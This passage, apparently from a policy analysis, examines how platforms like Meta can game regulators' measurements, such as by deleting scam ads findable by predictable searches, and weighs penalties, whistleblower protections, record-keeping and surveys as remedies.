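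Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. One document described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the end of the campaign, staff had found no scam ads in these searches for four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta later prepared lists of likely search terms for other countries.

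Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it disingenuous to suggest that the deletions were misleading. He said that the ads had gone from the platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. He also said that users' reports of scams had halved in the past year.

Stone is right that each deletion removed a real scam, but deleting the ads that a regulator's searches find could make the decline in scams look larger than it is. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulator's usual searches find 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the regulator sees a fall of 100%, although the true fall is only 5%. A random sample of all the ads would have shown a fall of about 5%.

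Regulators' searches were vulnerable to gaming because Meta could predict them. A survey of users is less vulnerable, as long as the platform doesn't know who will answer. If the same volunteers took part every month and the platform could identify their accounts, it could improve only their feeds. Regulators should therefore keep respondents' identities confidential and regularly replace some of the respondents.

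### A penalty for hiding

The hiding model in the previous section compared the cost of hiding a drop with *R*, the cost of reporting it, but left out the risk of punishment. Let *F* be the expected penalty for hiding, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the firm has to pay it. The firm now hides only if

*k*(*d* − *T*)²/2 + *F* < *R*, which is the same as *d* < *T* + √(2(*R* − *F*)/*k*).

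With *R* = 8 and *k* = 4, again in millions of dollars, an expected penalty of 6 cuts the hidden range above the threshold from 2 points to 1, and a penalty of 8 removes it.

| Expected penalty | Hidden range if a report costs $8 million | Hidden range if a report costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | 1 point |
| $1.5 million | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| $2 million | 1.7 points | None |
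| $6 million | 1 point | None |
| $8 million | None | None |

The table supports mild consequences for reporting and severe ones for hiding. If the chance of detection is 20%, stopping all hiding takes a fine of $40 million when a report costs the firm $8 million, but only $10 million when it costs $2 million. A penalty too small to stop all hiding first deters the firms with the most to conceal, because they already spend the most on hiding. With an expected penalty of $6 million, firms stop hiding drops between 2 and 3 points but still hide those between 1 and 2 points.

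The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, which had revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024, the maximum would be nearly $10 billion. Fines of that size have little effect if firms don't expect to pay them. The European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took two years to issue the first fine under the Act.

Meta's response to a law in Taiwan suggests that large and predictable penalties can make firms comply. Regulators first asked Meta to verify advertisers of financial products, and it sought more time. They then extended the rule to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. According to documents described in Carrier Management, staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply before the deadline. Taiwan fined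 it about $590,000 for four violations in 2025.

Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads have since fallen by 96%, though it also introduced its own scanning system and a public reporting portal. In Meta's tests, verification accounted for a smaller reduction, of up to 29%. The tests also showed that Meta's systems sent many of the blocked ads to users in other countries. A platform might similarly confine its improvements to the one state that had a divergence trigger.

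A regulator can count unverified ads, but proving that a firm neglected its holdout on purpose would be much harder. If an honest firm faced a 5% chance of wrongly paying a $40 million fine, its expected loss would be $2 million, the same as the lower cost of a report. Severe penalties should therefore require evidence of intent, such as an instruction to stop retraining the holdout's models. The regulator could also waive the fine for a firm that corrected its own figures before anyone complained.

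### Insiders and records

Employees are the most likely source of such evidence. Suppose ten people know that a firm is deliberately neglecting its holdout, and each has an independent 3% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one tells is 26%, so a fine of about $30 million would produce an expected penalty of $8 million. If only two people know, because they quietly chose a flattering survey question, the chance is about 6%, and the fine would have to be about $135 million to produce the same expected penalty.

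Making employees more willing to speak therefore reduces the fine that the regulator needs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists at technology companies usually sign broad confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. A law could make those agreements unenforceable when an employee reports to the regulator, forbid retaliation, and allow the employee to hand over documents. The regulator would still have to investigate each tip, because an employee may see only part of a project or mistake an ordinary engineering decision for an attempt to game the trigger.

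Employees' accounts are easier to check if the firm has to keep records. The law could require it to preserve survey answers, group assignments, the frozen code, retraining dates and the reasons for stopping any study. X once told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but, according to Albert, did not provide it. If the law treated missing records as unfavourable to the firm, the firm would gain nothing by destroying them. Lawfare points out that experiment results are averages over large groups, so keeping them poses little risk to users' privacy. Individual survey answers are more sensitive and would need stronger protection.

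Lawsuits can expose records that no regulator thought to request. In American courts, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other through discovery. *What US Lawsuits Reveal About Platform Design That DSA Reports Don’t* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) gives an example from Instagram. Meta's EU risk assessments describe tools for identifying and blocking suspicious adults, but plaintiffs cite internal figures suggesting that in three months of 2023, Instagram recommended adults suspected of inappropriate interactions with children to nearly 2 million minors.

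Discovery in a lawsuit usually comes years after the harm and covers only what is relevant to that case. A settlement may end the case before the public sees much of the evidence. Litigation can punish a firm that hid a large drop in satisfaction, but it is too slow and uncertain to replace an annual check.

### When it pays not to know

Discovery also gives firms a reason to avoid creating evidence. Suppose a voluntary study would lead to product improvements worth $4 million on average, but has a 30% chance of finding a harm that would cost the firm $20 million in court. The expected legal cost is $6 million, so the firm doesn't run the study. Penalties for hiding harm can also discourage studies if they apply only to harm the firm knew about.

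Technology companies can't avoid all such knowledge. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that these companies' products collect data on users' behaviour in ordinary operation, so the companies may be more likely than other industries to come across harm. But activity logs don't record satisfaction, and a firm worried about lawsuits can stop asking users whether they are satisfied.

A compulsory core set of measures would remove that choice, as long as the law treated a missing result as a drop large enough to require a report. The law could also bar plaintiffs from using the compulsory survey as evidence against the firm. This would make firms less hostile to the rule but deprive injured users of evidence that might be hard to find elsewhere. A narrower protection would cover only the first report of a problem, so plaintiffs could still sue a firm that learned of a harm and left it in place.

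### Which kinds of gaming each remedy reaches

| Gaming method | Assigned auditors with back-checks | Outside surveys and data access | Penalties, records and insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the feed to an unnamed proxy | Partly, if auditors can see team targets | Rarely, because outsiders don't know the target | Partly, through internal messages |
| Choosing a flattering question | Only if the law fixes the question | Yes, by asking a different one | Only if the choice is illegal |
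| Neglecting or contaminating the holdout | Yes, if back-checks cover upkeep | Rarely | Yes, if several engineers know |
| Timing launches around the measurement | Partly, through launch logs | Partly, through frequent surveys | Only with evidence of intent |
| Falsifying answers | Yes | Only if the difference is large | Yes |
| Not measuring at all | No | Yes | No, and may encourage it unless measurement is compulsory |

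Auditors and insiders are most useful against gaming that takes work inside the firm, such as neglecting a holdout. Wording a survey question to draw favourable answers takes less effort and leaves less evidence, so an outside survey is the better defence against it. None of these remedies would reveal harm that the firm misses even when it measures honestly, such as a loss of satisfaction that spreads from production users to the holdout through the production users' posts.

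A regulator with a limited budget should probably start with assigned auditors, back-checks and a small survey of its own. Heavy fines are easy to write into law, but they deter hiding only if firms have reason to expect that auditors, outside surveys or employees will expose it.
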